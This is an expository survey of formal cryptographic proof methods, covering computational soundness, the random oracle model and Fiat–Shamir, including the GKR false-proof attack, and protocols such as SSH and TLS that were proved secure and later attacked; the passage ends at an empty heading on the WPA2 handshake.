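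Their proof starts from a mapping lemma for symmetric encryption. It then arranges all possible symbolic runs of each process in a tree and replaces the contents of every honest ciphertext with zeros of the same length. Security against chosen-ciphertext attacks ensures that no efficient attacker can detect the replacement. If the processes are observationally equivalent, the two trees are identical after the replacement, so no efficient attacker can tell the original processes apart.

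The theorem assumes that even the attacker's keys come from the proper key generator. Comon-Lundh and Cortier explained why with an artificial encryption scheme whose genuine keys all begin with 0. Given a key that begins with 1, the decryption algorithm ignores the ciphertext and outputs the rest of the key. The scheme still meets the standard definition of security, which concerns only genuine keys. But an attacker who supplies a false key can make any ciphertext appear to contain a message they choose, which no symbolic rule allows.

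Comon-Lundh and Cortier found that an obvious remedy, a rule that lets the symbolic attacker create a false key for a given ciphertext and message, is not enough. A false key can also work on a ciphertext that the attacker has never seen, or on several ciphertexts at once. Further rules for those cases still did not cover the case where an honest user encrypts a message with a false key and the ciphertext later decrypts to something else. Comon-Lundh and Cortier cite a more drastic solution by Backes, in which decrypting with a dishonest key may produce any term.

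### A common framework

Each of these results applies to particular cryptographic operations and a particular protocol language. *A Composable Computational Soundness Notion* (Cortier and Warinschi, 2011) reports that adding an operation typically meant redoing most of the work, and proposes a definition of soundness intended to avoid this. *CoSP* (Backes, Hofheinz and Unruh, 2009) had already addressed the related problem of the many protocol languages. Its framework separates the proof about the cryptography from the proof about the language, so covering x operations and y languages takes x + y proofs instead of x · y.

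A CoSP protocol is a tree. At each node the protocol computes something, sends a message to the attacker, receives one, or lets the attacker choose the next branch. The same tree can run on symbolic terms or on bit strings. *Computational Soundness Results for Stateful Applied π Calculus* (Shao, Qin and Feng, 2016) states the condition for a cryptographic implementation to be sound for a class of protocols. Whenever all symbolic runs of an efficient protocol in the class have a trace property that a program can check efficiently, all its computational runs must have that property too, except with negligible probability.

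Backes, Hofheinz and Unruh used CoSP to prove the first soundness result against active attackers for protocols that use public-key encryption and signatures and are written in the full applied pi-calculus, a standard language for describing them. Shao and colleagues extended the result to protocols that keep changeable data in memory, as security chips do. They covered the input languages of the tools SAPIC and StatVerif, with some restrictions on how protocols may match and store data. Their new work dealt only with the languages, and they took the cryptographic part from existing CoSP proofs.

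### Which protocols meet the conditions

The theorems differ in detail, but most require some version of the conditions below. The examples include TLS, which secures web connections, and Kerberos, which lets users log in to a network's services.

| Condition | Why the proof needs it | Where practice departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption is secure against chosen ciphertexts | Honest users decrypt what the attacker sends | ElGamal; the RSA padding used in TLS up to version 1.2 |
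| Every encryption uses fresh randomness | Repeated encryptions of one message must look unrelated | Disk encryption, where the same data in the same place gives the same ciphertext |
| Tags ensure that each string has only one reading | Each bit string must translate into one term | Programs that simply join fields together |
| All keys come from the proper generator | Security definitions do not cover other keys | RSA key exchange in TLS up to version 1.2, where a dishonest client can choose the session secret |
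| Users never send decryption keys, or only in limited ways | A reduction cannot encrypt a secret key that it does not have | Kerberos, where servers send session keys encrypted under other shared keys |

A protocol that violates a condition may still be secure, but the theorem does not apply to it. Kerberos is an example, and *A Survey of Symbolic Methods in Computational Analysis of Cryptographic Systems* lists two computational proofs for it, one by Backes and other researchers and one carried out by machine.

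Researchers have relaxed several of the conditions, often by tightening another. Micciancio and Warinschi found that users may send symmetric keys encrypted under public keys, provided that no symmetric key encrypts another. Kerberos does not meet that restriction. *Computational Soundness of Passively Secure Encryption in Presence of Active Adversaries* (Meiser, 2010) requires only security against chosen-plaintext attacks, but it covers only protocols whose users never decrypt a message from the attacker, which rules out the normal use of encryption on an open network.

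According to *Computational Soundness of Symbolic Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2013), the first soundness theorem for zero-knowledge proofs relied on cryptographic assumptions so strong that only highly inefficient schemes satisfied them. The paper gives weaker assumptions that existing efficient schemes meet. *Computational Soundness without Protocol Restrictions* (Backes, Malik and Unruh, 2012) aimed to remove all restrictions on protocols, including the bans on key cycles and dishonest keys.

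Even when a protocol meets every condition, the guarantee is usually asymptotic, meaning only that the attacker's chance of success is a negligible function of the key length. Such a function can still be close to 1 at the key length in use, so an engineer cannot tell from the theorem whether 2,048 bits are enough. Deciding that requires an explicit bound, such as the one worked out above for the mapping lemma, and an estimate of how hard the encryption scheme is to break.

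*A Symbolic Logic with Concrete Bounds for Cryptographic Protocols* (Datta, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) builds the bound into the proof rules. Each statement carries an error probability that depends on the key length and the attacker's running time. Axioms about signatures and random numbers introduce the errors, and the rules add them up. The total can guide the choice of key length. The logic does not cover encryption. It can prove that something bad does not happen, but not that something good eventually does.

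### Why exclusive or defeats simulation

Many protocols use exclusive or (XOR), which combines two strings of equal length bit by bit. Under its symbolic rules, the order of the inputs does not matter and combining a string with itself gives zeros, so anyone who has m₁ and the XOR of m₁ and m₂ can recover m₂. Backes and Pfitzmann first published their negative results on XOR in *Limits of the Cryptographic Realization of Dolev-Yao-Style XOR* (2005), and gave a fuller account in an extended version.

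Every soundness theorem that covers secrecy faces a problem with XOR. In the usual symbolic model, an attacker who sees the XOR of two unknown messages learns neither of them. But if both are long enough English texts, a codebreaker can recover them because English is so predictable. Backes and Pfitzmann (2009), in *Limits of the BRSIM/UC Soundness of Dolev-Yao-style XOR*, concluded that the symbolic model must let the attacker recover the components of an XOR unless at least one of them is uniformly random. This correction is easy to make and leaves the model recognisably symbolic.

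The other problem concerns simulation, and they found no reasonable way around it. Suppose the attacker and an honest user both know two messages, m₁ and m₂. The attacker sends the user their XOR, which the user combines with m₁ to get m₂. To reproduce this in the ideal system, a simulator must describe the attacker's string as a symbolic term. But it sees only the combined string, and a great many pairs of messages have the same XOR, so it will almost certainly choose the wrong pair. The user will then get something other than m₂ and notice the difference.

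The ideal system could compute XOR on actual bit strings, so that the choice of pair would no longer matter. Backes and Pfitzmann therefore gave a second example. The attacker sends a random string r. The user has the library XOR r with the user's signature on some document and output the result as ordinary data. Anyone who XORs that result with r again gets the signature and can verify it. To match this behavior, the ideal system would have to produce a real digital signature, but the symbolic model is useful only because it avoids doing real cryptography.

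The argument still holds under several changes to the set-up, such as adding type tags to the messages. It does not apply to attackers who only listen, for whom Backes and Pfitzmann proved a positive result. It also does not rule out weaker notions of soundness or theorems for restricted classes of protocols.

### Why hash functions defeat it too

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string. In the symbolic model, hash(m) is a term, nobody can recover m from it, and different messages always have different hashes. *Limits of the Reactive Simulatability/UC of Dolev-Yao Models with Hashes* (Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner, 2005) showed that this model has no sound implementation in the simulation sense.

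In the main example, a user picks a long random message, gives it to the attacker outside the system, and sends its hash through the system. The real attacker hashes the message and finds that the two hashes match. In the ideal system, the simulator learns only that the user has sent the hash of some unknown term. It must give the attacker a bit string for that hash, but without the message it can only guess. The attacker's check then fails and exposes the simulation. Cryptographers call this the commitment problem because a hash commits its sender to a message before the message becomes known.

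Allowing the ideal attacker to open hashes solves this case but not the reverse one, where the attacker sends the hash and the user does the checking. The simulator then has to work out the message from its hash, which a collision-resistant function that shortens its input is designed to make infeasible. Banning application data from hashes does not help either, because users can encode any message in their choice of which nonces from a list to hash.

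Backes and colleagues did find restricted cases where soundness holds, such as when users hash only single nonces. It also holds for the usual symbolic model if a random oracle replaces the hash function, because the simulator then sees every query and chooses the answers. As with XOR, the impossibility result concerns simulation-based soundness and does not mean that protocols with hashes are insecure.

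### Proving the computational claim directly

A soundness theorem lets people keep using their symbolic tools, as long as its conditions hold. The alternative is to write computer-aided proofs directly in the computational model.

Blanchet's tool CryptoVerif builds proofs as sequences of games, as cryptographers do by hand. The first game is the protocol together with the attacker. Each step changes the game slightly, and the tool bounds how much this can affect the attacker's chance of winning. In the last game, that chance is clearly small, and usually zero. Adding the bounds from each step to the chance in the last game gives a bound on the attacker's chance against the original protocol.

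A typical step concerns message authentication codes, which are short tags that only holders of a shared key can compute. In the original game, the recipient runs the verification algorithm on each tag. In the next game, the recipient also looks up whether an honest user authenticated that message, and rejects it if not. The two games differ only if the attacker forges a tag, so the probability that they differ is at most the probability of a forgery. CryptoVerif stores the values of all variables from all sessions in arrays, which makes such look-ups easy to automate.

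CryptoVerif can prove simple protocols without help. When a transformation fails, the tool suggests others to try first, and for difficult protocols the user can choose the main steps. As Blanchet explains, bad guidance can prevent a proof but cannot produce a false one, as long as the stated assumptions about the cryptography are true. The proof gives an explicit bound that depends on the number of sessions and the probability of breaking each cryptographic component, so one can calculate it for a real system.

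EasyCrypt gives users more control than CryptoVerif, which allows subtler arguments but requires more work. Users write each game as a small probabilistic program and prove how it relates to the next, while automatic solvers handle the routine logic. Blanchet notes that this becomes tedious for large protocols with many large games. Users have mostly applied EasyCrypt to components such as encryption schemes and signatures, but they have also verified voting protocols and a key protocol of Amazon's key management service.

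EasyCrypt's predecessor, CertiCrypt, was a library for the proof assistant Coq. It defined the meaning of programs inside Coq and built its proof rules on that definition. In EasyCrypt, Barthe explains, the rules are part of the tool and no formal definition of program behaviour underlies them. This makes new rules easier to add, but users have to trust that the rules are correct.

Earlier symbolic models list what the attacker can do, but Bana and Comon-Lundh list what it cannot do and permit everything else. For example, the attacker cannot distinguish the encryptions of two messages of equal length. Each restriction is an axiom that follows from a computational assumption about the cryptography. A protocol is secure if any attack would contradict the axioms.

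An oversight has different consequences in the two approaches. If a Dolev–Yao model omits an operation, the symbolic attacker is weaker than the real one, and the model may yield a proof for an insecure protocol. A missing axiom makes the symbolic attacker too strong, so at worst the proof cannot be completed. Bana, Adão and Sakurada found the confusion between nonces and pairs in the Needham–Schroeder–Lowe protocol this way, because no axiom ruled it out until they added one.

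Squirrel, an interactive proof assistant based on this approach, can handle protocols that keep state. When Blanchet described it in 2023, its guarantee was weaker than the standard one because the number of sessions could not depend on the key length. The standard definition lets that number grow as a polynomial in the key length.

### Refining the symbolic model

Symbolic tools remain in wide use. One of the main ones is Tamarin, which carries out the symbolic analysis for SAPIC. Between 2019 and 2023 Cas Cremers and colleagues made Tamarin's attacker more realistic by letting it exploit specific weaknesses of real cryptography. For signatures, the attacker can create a new key under which an existing signature is valid, the weakness that Backes and colleagues had prevented in their library by attaching the key. The usual model of Diffie–Hellman key exchange assumes a mathematical group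 with no unsafe elements. The refined model includes elements that confine the shared secret to a few possible values, and points that do not lie on the intended elliptic curve. For authenticated encryption, the attacker can produce a ciphertext that decrypts successfully under two different keys.

With these additions, Tamarin can find attacks that the standard model misses. A proof still does not cover weaknesses that nobody has added to the model, so the approach improves the search for attacks more than it strengthens what a proof guarantees.

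### The field in 2025 and 2026

Direct computational proofs are now an established alternative to soundness theorems. Barthe's 2026 survey describes eight lines of work on machine-checked proofs in the computational model, with CertiCrypt and EasyCrypt counted as one. Soundness theorems still cover less than symbolic tools accept as input. XOR is the clearest case, since several tools support it although Backes and Pfitzmann's result rules out a general simulation-based theorem for it.

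Much current work concerns attackers with quantum computers. A classical reduction may run the attacker as a subroutine, record its state and restart it from an earlier point, but it cannot in general copy a quantum attacker's state. Proof rules valid for ordinary attackers therefore need rechecking. Barthe reports that EasyCrypt and Squirrel support proofs against quantum attackers, and that researchers have used a related logic, qRHL, to verify a construction that several of the new post-quantum encryption schemes depend on.

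## The random oracle: an ideal hash function

Most deployed protocols use a hash function, but the usual symbolic model of hashing has no sound implementation in the simulation sense. In proofs about these protocols, cryptographers often replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary public function like the one in Black and colleagues' encryption scheme. The deployed protocol still uses a real hash function such as SHA-3. A 1998 result shows that no soundness theorem can justify replacing the oracle with a real hash function for all schemes.

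Anyone in the model, including the adversary, can send the oracle an input and get back a random string. Repeating an input always returns the same string, no matter who sends it. Nobody has a description of the function, since a list of its outputs for 256-bit inputs alone would have 2²⁵⁶ entries. A real hash function, by contrast, is a short program that anyone can download.

In *Random Oracles are Practical*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) set out the method and presented it as a bridge between cryptographic theory and practice. The designer proves a protocol secure with a random oracle, then replaces the oracle with an "appropriately chosen" function. The paper's main argument was that protocols designed this way were much faster than those with standard proofs.

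A random oracle makes proofs easier because an adversary who hasn't queried an input knows nothing about its output. The proof can bound the adversary's chances by counting queries. If an attack works only when the hash equals one particular 256-bit value, an adversary who makes 2⁵⁰ queries succeeds with probability at most 2⁵⁰ · 2⁻²⁵⁶ = 2⁻²⁰⁶. Standard assumptions about hash functions are too weak for this argument. Collision resistance, for example, means only that nobody can find two inputs with the same output. The outputs of a collision-resistant function may have an obvious pattern.

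### The Fiat–Shamir transform

A main use of the random oracle is justifying the Fiat–Shamir transform, which removes the interaction from an interactive proof. In such a proof, a prover convinces a verifier of a claim by answering challenges the verifier picks at random. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares this to a student who locks 100 homework answers in separate boxes before learning which ten the teacher will open. If 30 answers are wrong, the teacher misses all of them only about 2% of the time.

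People who weren't in the room have less reason to be convinced, since the teacher and the student could have agreed on the ten boxes beforehand. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed computing each challenge as a hash of everything sent so far. The prover can then compute the challenges alone and publish the whole exchange as a single proof, which anyone can check later.

Fiat and Shamir used the idea to turn identification schemes into digital signatures. Blockchains now rely on it for proofs that an outside server ran a program correctly, and *zkComposer* (2026) describes it as standard in systems that prove what a neural network computed. Its use is still spreading. Orrù (2026) is drafting a general specification, *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, for an internet research group.

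David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the transform is secure when the hash function is a random oracle. A cheating prover cannot predict the challenge before fixing the messages being hashed, but can change a message and try again. If a false claim passes a random challenge with probability ε, then at least one of q attempts succeeds with probability at most about qε, which is still tiny when ε is small enough. Protocols with many rounds need a stronger property, roughly that the prover has only a small chance of escaping detection in each round.

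### Schemes that fail with every hash function

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, proved that some encryption and signature schemes are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. For any one fixed function f, it is almost trivial to design a protocol that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with f. The user sends a message m to the oracle and reveals a secret if the answer is f(m). This almost never happens with a random oracle, but replacing the oracle with f means the secret is always revealed.

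That example defeats only one function, and a designer could choose another. Canetti and colleagues therefore let the designer pick a function at random from a large family after the scheme is fixed, and publish its description, s. They asked what property such a family would need.

Canetti and colleagues call a relation *evasive* if nobody with access to a random oracle can feasibly find an input that stands in that relation to its output. "The output is all zeros" is evasive, unlike "the output begins with a zero". A natural requirement for a family of hash functions is *correlation intractability*, which means that for every evasive relation, an attacker who has the function's description cannot feasibly find such an input.

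No family has this property if its functions accept inputs as long as their own descriptions. The counterexample is the relation in which the input describes a function in the family and the output is that function's value on its own description. Each attempt to satisfy this relation with a random oracle succeeds with negligible probability, but anyone can satisfy it with a real function from the family by using the function's published description s as the input. This leaves open whether families restricted to shorter inputs could have the property.

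Canetti and colleagues used this to create insecure schemes by altering secure ones to fail for anyone who demonstrates such a relationship. A single scheme had to fail for every family, including families whose functions take longer to compute than the scheme is allowed to run. To handle those families, they used short proofs of long computations, which the scheme can check quickly. The same alteration works for practically any cryptographic application, and the altered version is as secure as the original in the random oracle model.

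A soundness theorem for random oracles would state conditions under which a real hash function can replace the oracle. The 1998 result shows that these conditions cannot concern only the hash function, so at least one must restrict the scheme. The result also refuted a common belief that a random-oracle proof rules out structural flaws and leaves only weaknesses in the particular hash function.

The three disagreed about what to conclude and printed their separate opinions at the end of the paper. Canetti considered the random oracle a bad abstraction, partly because it weakens the link between a scheme's security and hard problems. If a random-oracle proof assumes that the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, breaking every implementation of the scheme would not necessarily give anyone a way to solve that problem. Goldreich thought random-oracle proofs were at most a sanity check, useful for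 discarding bad designs, and advised against publishing them while people misunderstood them.

Halevi still preferred standards with random-oracle proofs to standards without them, since the proofs rule out a broad class of attacks, but wanted to know why the method had worked so well and found pure luck an unsatisfying explanation. Some of the schemes might be insecure in ways that take longer to discover, or the schemes might share a protective feature that nobody had identified.

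### Why practitioners set the result aside

Canetti and colleagues called their own schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the problem. Matthew Green (2025) writes in *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)* that the counterexamples in effect contained a visible back door for anyone who knew the hash function's code, so practitioners decided not to deploy schemes with such back doors and carried on as before.

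Later counterexamples came closer to practice. In *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2003) showed that the Fiat-Shamir transform can turn secure identification schemes into insecure signature schemes, whatever hash function is used, though they had again designed the schemes for this purpose. In 2019 Bartusek and colleagues showed that a standard way of building proofs from hash functions can also fail, but at least one component still had to be artificial.

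In *The random oracle model*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) reviewed two decades of experience and argued that there was no evidence that a proof's need for a random oracle indicates a real weakness. Quanta Magazine reports that in 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency ether, was planning to offer a reward for attacks on Fiat–Shamir with a hash function called Poseidon. Ron Rothblum reviewed the draft announcement and was startled that the foundation's cryptographers had not heard of the counterexamples. He then began collaborating with two researchers there.

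### False proofs in a standard protocol

The collaboration led to an attack on a protocol that nobody had designed to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) studied proofs based on the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum. GKR checks computations written as arithmetic circuits, which consist of layers of additions and multiplications over a finite field. The number of layers is the circuit's depth.

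In GKR, the verifier represents the claimed output as a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point. The prover and verifier then reduce the claim about the output to a claim about the layer before it, and repeat this until they reach the input, which the verifier can check. A false output corresponds to a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field, so the verifier almost always detects a false output.

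Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, gives an explicit bound for circuits that check changes to a Merkle tree, a data structure built from hashes. If the circuit has 2^s outputs and its i-th layer reads 2^(sᵢ) wires, the verifier accepts invalid data with probability at most

(s + Σᵢ (8sᵢ + 1)) / |F|.

This is about 2⁻¹¹¹ for 2²⁰ outputs, fifty layers that each read 2²⁰ wires, and a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements. Kim checked parts of the argument in Isabelle/HOL. However, all the bounds are for the interactive protocol, in which the verifier chooses the challenges at random.

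Deployed systems usually add a secret input, which the prover commits to at the start. The prover then claims that some secret input makes the circuit produce the stated output. Khovratovich and colleagues proved that the Fiat–Shamir version of this system is insecure for every choice of hash function and commitment scheme, if the system accepts circuits slightly deeper than those needed to compute both. A cheating prover who can choose the circuit can then make the verifier accept a false claim every time, with little computation.

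The interactive proof works because the verifier picks the random point after the prover has fixed the circuit. Under Fiat–Shamir, a program computes that point. A circuit powerful enough for general computation can run the same program, so its true output can depend on the point in a way that makes the check fail to distinguish it from the false one.

Arnon and Yogev (2025) explain in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* why the random-oracle proof does not cover this case. The proof fixes the interactive protocol before introducing the oracle. The circuit in the model has no access to the oracle, so it cannot compute the challenges, but it can compute them once a real hash function replaces the oracle.

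In a second theorem, Khovratovich and colleagues show that, given almost any circuit and any desired output, they can construct another circuit that computes the same function but lets a prover falsely "prove" that output. Security therefore depends on how the circuit is written as well as what it computes. Testing would not expose the altered circuit, because it gives the correct output for every input. The attack does not appear to work when the circuit has a simple standard form, as in some specialised uses of GKR.

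Khovratovich and colleagues warned the company Polyhedra, whose proof system Expander uses GKR, and it issued a patch based on their suggestions. The natural defence is to restrict circuits so that they cannot compute the hash function, but it is not known whether that is enough. Arnon and Yogev also consider this restriction highly impractical, since engineers want hash functions to be simple and proof systems to handle large circuits. They instead require the prover to solve a puzzle before each challenge, so that computing the challenge takes more work than the circuit can do. Their security proof covers only protocols with three messages and uses a modified random oracle model in which circuits can query the oracle.

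### Statements generated by programs

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to rank-1 constraint satisfaction (R1CS), another widely used format. An R1CS statement describes a computation as a list of equations, each of which sets the product of two linear expressions equal to a third. People usually write a program, and software generates the equations from it.

Fenzi showed that if the generating process is expressive enough, an attacker who controls the program can prove false statements. The attack applies to any protocol in which a cheating prover can prepare a convincing exchange before committing to the statement, including variants of the published proof systems Spartan and Aurora. Deriving the first challenge from the generated equations instead of the program prevents it. Fenzi proved that the system is then as secure as the same protocol applied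 to equations that do not come from a program. That protocol still requires its own argument for security under Fiat–Shamir.

### Are the new counterexamples still contrived?

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Bruce Schneier (2025) found the GKR result exciting as theory but did not expect it to lead to practical attacks. He called its setting "still highly contrived". He also wrote that the result makes general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir impossible, but Goldwasser and Kalai had already ruled out a proof covering every protocol in 2003. The newer result rules out a proof for a specific, commonly used protocol, at least if the attacker can choose the circuit.

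Random-oracle schemes also have a long record of use. Green notes that when a hash function has caused a deployed protocol to fail, it has almost always had an obvious defect, such as collisions. But most of this experience comes from signatures and similar schemes, where the designer chooses the computation and an attacker cannot change it. Gjøsteen (2025), in *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, wrote that the GKR result has no bearing on these traditional uses. The record is much weaker evidence about systems that prove the results of arbitrary programs, which are newer and may accept programs from people with a reason to cheat.

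Gjøsteen suggested that such systems might be roughly safe as long as people choose their circuits independently of the hash function, then added sarcastically that everyone in the field is an honest expert. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Quanta Magazine that developers were unlikely to adopt a malicious program, because other programs would probably be more efficient. Canetti thought an attacker could get a malicious program past reviewers, since complex code is hard to audit and programmers often modify it for different operating systems. Yogev believed that someone could use the attack to steal money.

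A reviewer cannot reject a circuit just because it computes the Fiat–Shamir hash function, since some systems' circuits do so in normal operation. These systems prove that they have correctly checked other proofs, which lets them combine thousands of proofs into one. Green also worries that a malicious program could be several layers down in such a system, where an auditor may not have its code.

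Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols*, tried several algebraic attacks on Fiat–Shamir proofs that use weakened versions of Poseidon and obtained no meaningful forgeries. This is some evidence that Poseidon does not make those proofs easy to forge. It has little bearing on the GKR attack, which works with any hash function and does not depend on a weakness in it.

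For now, implementation errors may be a greater danger than the new attack, and Thaler was more worried about them. Some programmers have omitted the statement being proved from the hash input, and Khovratovich and colleagues cite several real attacks that resulted. Their own attack works even when programmers include the statement.

Of Halevi's explanations for the method's success, the most plausible for signatures now seems to be that they have a protective feature no one has identified. One candidate is that a signature scheme does not let an attacker introduce a computation that includes the hash function. General-purpose proof systems can lack that protection, and for them Halevi was right to suggest that some attacks take longer to find. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) reflects a common view among cryptographers, that security does not carry over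 from the random oracle model in general but a proof in the model is still strong evidence. That view is reasonable when the designer fixes the computation, but much harder to defend when the prover can also choose the program.

### What it costs to avoid the random oracle

For some protocols, cryptographers have found specific hash function properties that are enough to make Fiat–Shamir secure. According to *Does Fiat-Shamir Require a Cryptographic Hash Function?* by Chen, Lombardi and colleagues, this is possible only in special cases, and people usually rely on a heuristic argument. Kalai, Rothblum and Rothblum gave a proof of concept in 2017, but it needed strong assumptions about program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Their hash function was also far from practical.

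Later constructions use more standard assumptions, such as the hardness of certain lattice problems. According to Khovratovich and colleagues, most of them handle only computations with no secret input or limited forms of one, partly because of a known barrier to proving more general systems secure. Arnon and Yogev write that these constructions are also often inefficient in practice. Nearly all deployed systems with short non-interactive proofs therefore still depend on the assumption that security in the random oracle model carries over to real hash functions.

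Avoiding the random oracle can also make a protocol less secure. Koblitz and Menezes give several examples in which designers changed a protocol to get a proof without a random oracle and introduced new weaknesses. They also describe ECDSA+, a modification of the widely used signature scheme ECDSA that may be more secure in practice. Several reductions support ECDSA+ in the random oracle model combined with a similar idealisation of the underlying mathematical group. They knew of no security proof for ECDSA+ without those two idealisations.

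## Protocols that were proved secure and then attacked

Proofs that do not use random oracles have also failed to protect real protocols. When someone attacks a protocol that has a security proof, cryptographers can usually trace the failure to one of four causes:

- The model leaves out something that the attacker can see or change.
- The proof establishes one property, but users also need another.
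- The proof contains a mistake.
- The problem that the proof assumes to be hard is easier than people thought.

The repair depends on the cause. If the model left something out, for example, a more detailed model can include it, but no model or proof can make a scheme secure when the problem it assumes to be hard is actually easy.

### The SSH packet protocol

Administrators use SSH (Secure Shell) to log in to remote servers and manage them. SSH divides a connection into packets, encrypts each one and attaches a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only holders of a shared key can compute.

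Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and provably repairing the SSH authenticated encryption scheme*, found SSH's existing packet encryption insecure in the computational model. They proposed several small changes and proved that the modified versions keep messages secret and unaltered under chosen-ciphertext attacks. In a draft internet standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) told programmers that software with these changes "will provably resist" such attacks.

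The model treats decryption as a single operation in which the attacker submits a ciphertext and the recipient either accepts it or returns an error. All errors look the same, and after the first one the connection returns nothing else.

*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) described an attack that recovered parts of encrypted messages from OpenSSH, which together with its derivatives made up more than 80% of SSH installations. The attack could recover 32 bits of plaintext from any block of ciphertext with probability 2⁻¹⁸, about 16,000 times better than a blind guess. Each failed attempt ended the connection, so an attacker would need many connections carrying the same secret, as happens when a user sends the same password at every login.

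The model left out how SSH handles the length of a packet. SSH encrypts the length along with the packet's contents, so the recipient must decrypt it to learn how much data to wait for, and can check the MAC only after that data arrives. The recipient's behaviour therefore depends on decrypted data that it has not yet verified. The model also left out OpenSSH's different ways of reporting different errors and a real attacker's ability to deliver a packet piece by piece.

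One of the variants proved secure in 2002 used a fresh random starting value for each packet. If programmers had built it into OpenSSH in the obvious way, it would have been at least as vulnerable as the version it was meant to replace. Three other variants, including one based on counter mode, resisted the attacks, but Albrecht and colleagues warned that this did not prove them secure against attacks that exploit errors. Making all the error messages identical was not enough either, because the checks happen one after another, so the time before an error can reveal which check failed.

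Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, replaced the earlier model with one based on the SSH specifications and OpenSSH. In this model, the recipient stores incoming data until it has a full packet, as real software does. They proved counter mode secure in the model, under reasonable assumptions about the cipher and the MAC. They also wrote that the 2009 attacks "partially invalidate" the earlier analysis.

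SSH developers added encrypt-then-MAC, which computes the MAC from the ciphertext instead of the message, in 2012 and the cipher ChaCha20-Poly1305 in 2013. Albrecht and other researchers extended the proofs to cover both. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) then showed that with either addition, an attacker on the network can delete messages from the start of the encrypted connection without either side noticing. The attacker can use this, for example, to switch off a protection against guessing what a user types from the timing of keystrokes. In an internet-wide scan, 71.6% of SSH servers supported a vulnerable mode and 63.2% preferred one.

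Each side of an SSH connection numbers its packets with a counter and includes the number in the MAC, so that a missing packet causes an error. The proofs falsely assumed that both counters are at zero when encryption begins. SSH starts counting earlier, during the unencrypted handshake, when an attacker can influence the count. A reader could hardly have spotted the assumption, because the paper with the newer proofs omitted the detailed description of the encryption schemes. Bäumer and colleagues found it in separate work by Hansen and in the original analysis by Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre.

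A different proof had not relied on this assumption, because of a limitation in CryptoVerif. The tool could not store a counter that changes during a run, so when Cadé and Blanchet used it to analyse SSH, they let the attacker supply the packet numbers. But they were proving that the server is genuine and the session key is secret, and did not consider whether messages could go missing.

Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026), in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, have since built a model in which the attacker sets part of the connection's internal state, including the counters. They analysed eight encryption modes against three attackers of increasing strength. The main results are:

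| Mode | Attacker sees only ciphertexts | Attacker also learns the messages | Attacker chooses the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | Secure | Secure | Secure |
| Encrypt-and-MAC with CBC | Secure | Secure | Insecure |
| Encrypt-and-MAC with counter mode | Secure | Insecure | Insecure |
| Encrypt-then-MAC, all three versions | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Insecure | Insecure | Insecure |

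Encrypt-and-MAC, SSH's original method, computes the MAC from the unencrypted message. The Terrapin researchers had listed it as unaffected by their attack, but the new model shows that it is not always secure. When it is used with CBC, an attacker who can choose the messages can break it with a new attack.

The new proofs also assume that the cipher's block size grows with the security parameter. Schwenk and colleagues make this simplification because SSH adds only a limited amount of random padding to each packet, so an attacker's chance of guessing it is tiny but not negligible. They call the assumption reasonable, but real ciphers have fixed block sizes.

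### Authenticate-then-encrypt in TLS

TLS used a different order from SSH. Up to version 1.2, its standard method computed a MAC for the message and then encrypted the message and the MAC together. In *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications* (2001), Hugo Krawczyk showed that this order can be insecure even when the encryption scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attacks. He also proved, in the computational model, that it is safe with CBC mode and with stream ciphers, the two kinds of encryption TLS used.

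Because CBC encrypts whole blocks, TLS has to pad the last one. It adds the padding after computing the MAC, so the MAC does not protect it. Krawczyk's analysis did not include this step. A year later, Serge Vaudenay showed that if a recipient reveals whether the padding was valid, an attacker can use that to recover the message. Attacks of this kind became known as padding oracle attacks. Sending the same error message for bad padding and a bad MAC did not solve the problem. Albrecht and colleagues recount that researchers attacked the OpenSSL library through differences in how long it took to process the two errors.

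The designers of TLS then told programmers to make processing times as equal as possible. They acknowledged in the specification that a small difference would remain, but did not believe it was large enough to exploit. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton added padding to the model and proved the TLS method secure, provided an attacker cannot tell one kind of failure from another. Two years later, Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson measured the remaining time difference and used it to recover messages, in an attack they called Lucky Thirteen.

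Lucky Thirteen did not contradict the 2011 theorem, because a recipient with measurable timing differences does not meet the theorem's condition. Researchers could have added timing to the model, but protocol designers changed TLS instead. A 2014 extension let the two sides encrypt first and then compute the MAC, and TLS 1.3 removed the CBC modes.

SSH and TLS failed in closely related ways. In both protocols, the recipient had to act on decrypted data before checking that it was genuine, but the model treated everything the recipient did as one step.

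### The WPA2 handshake

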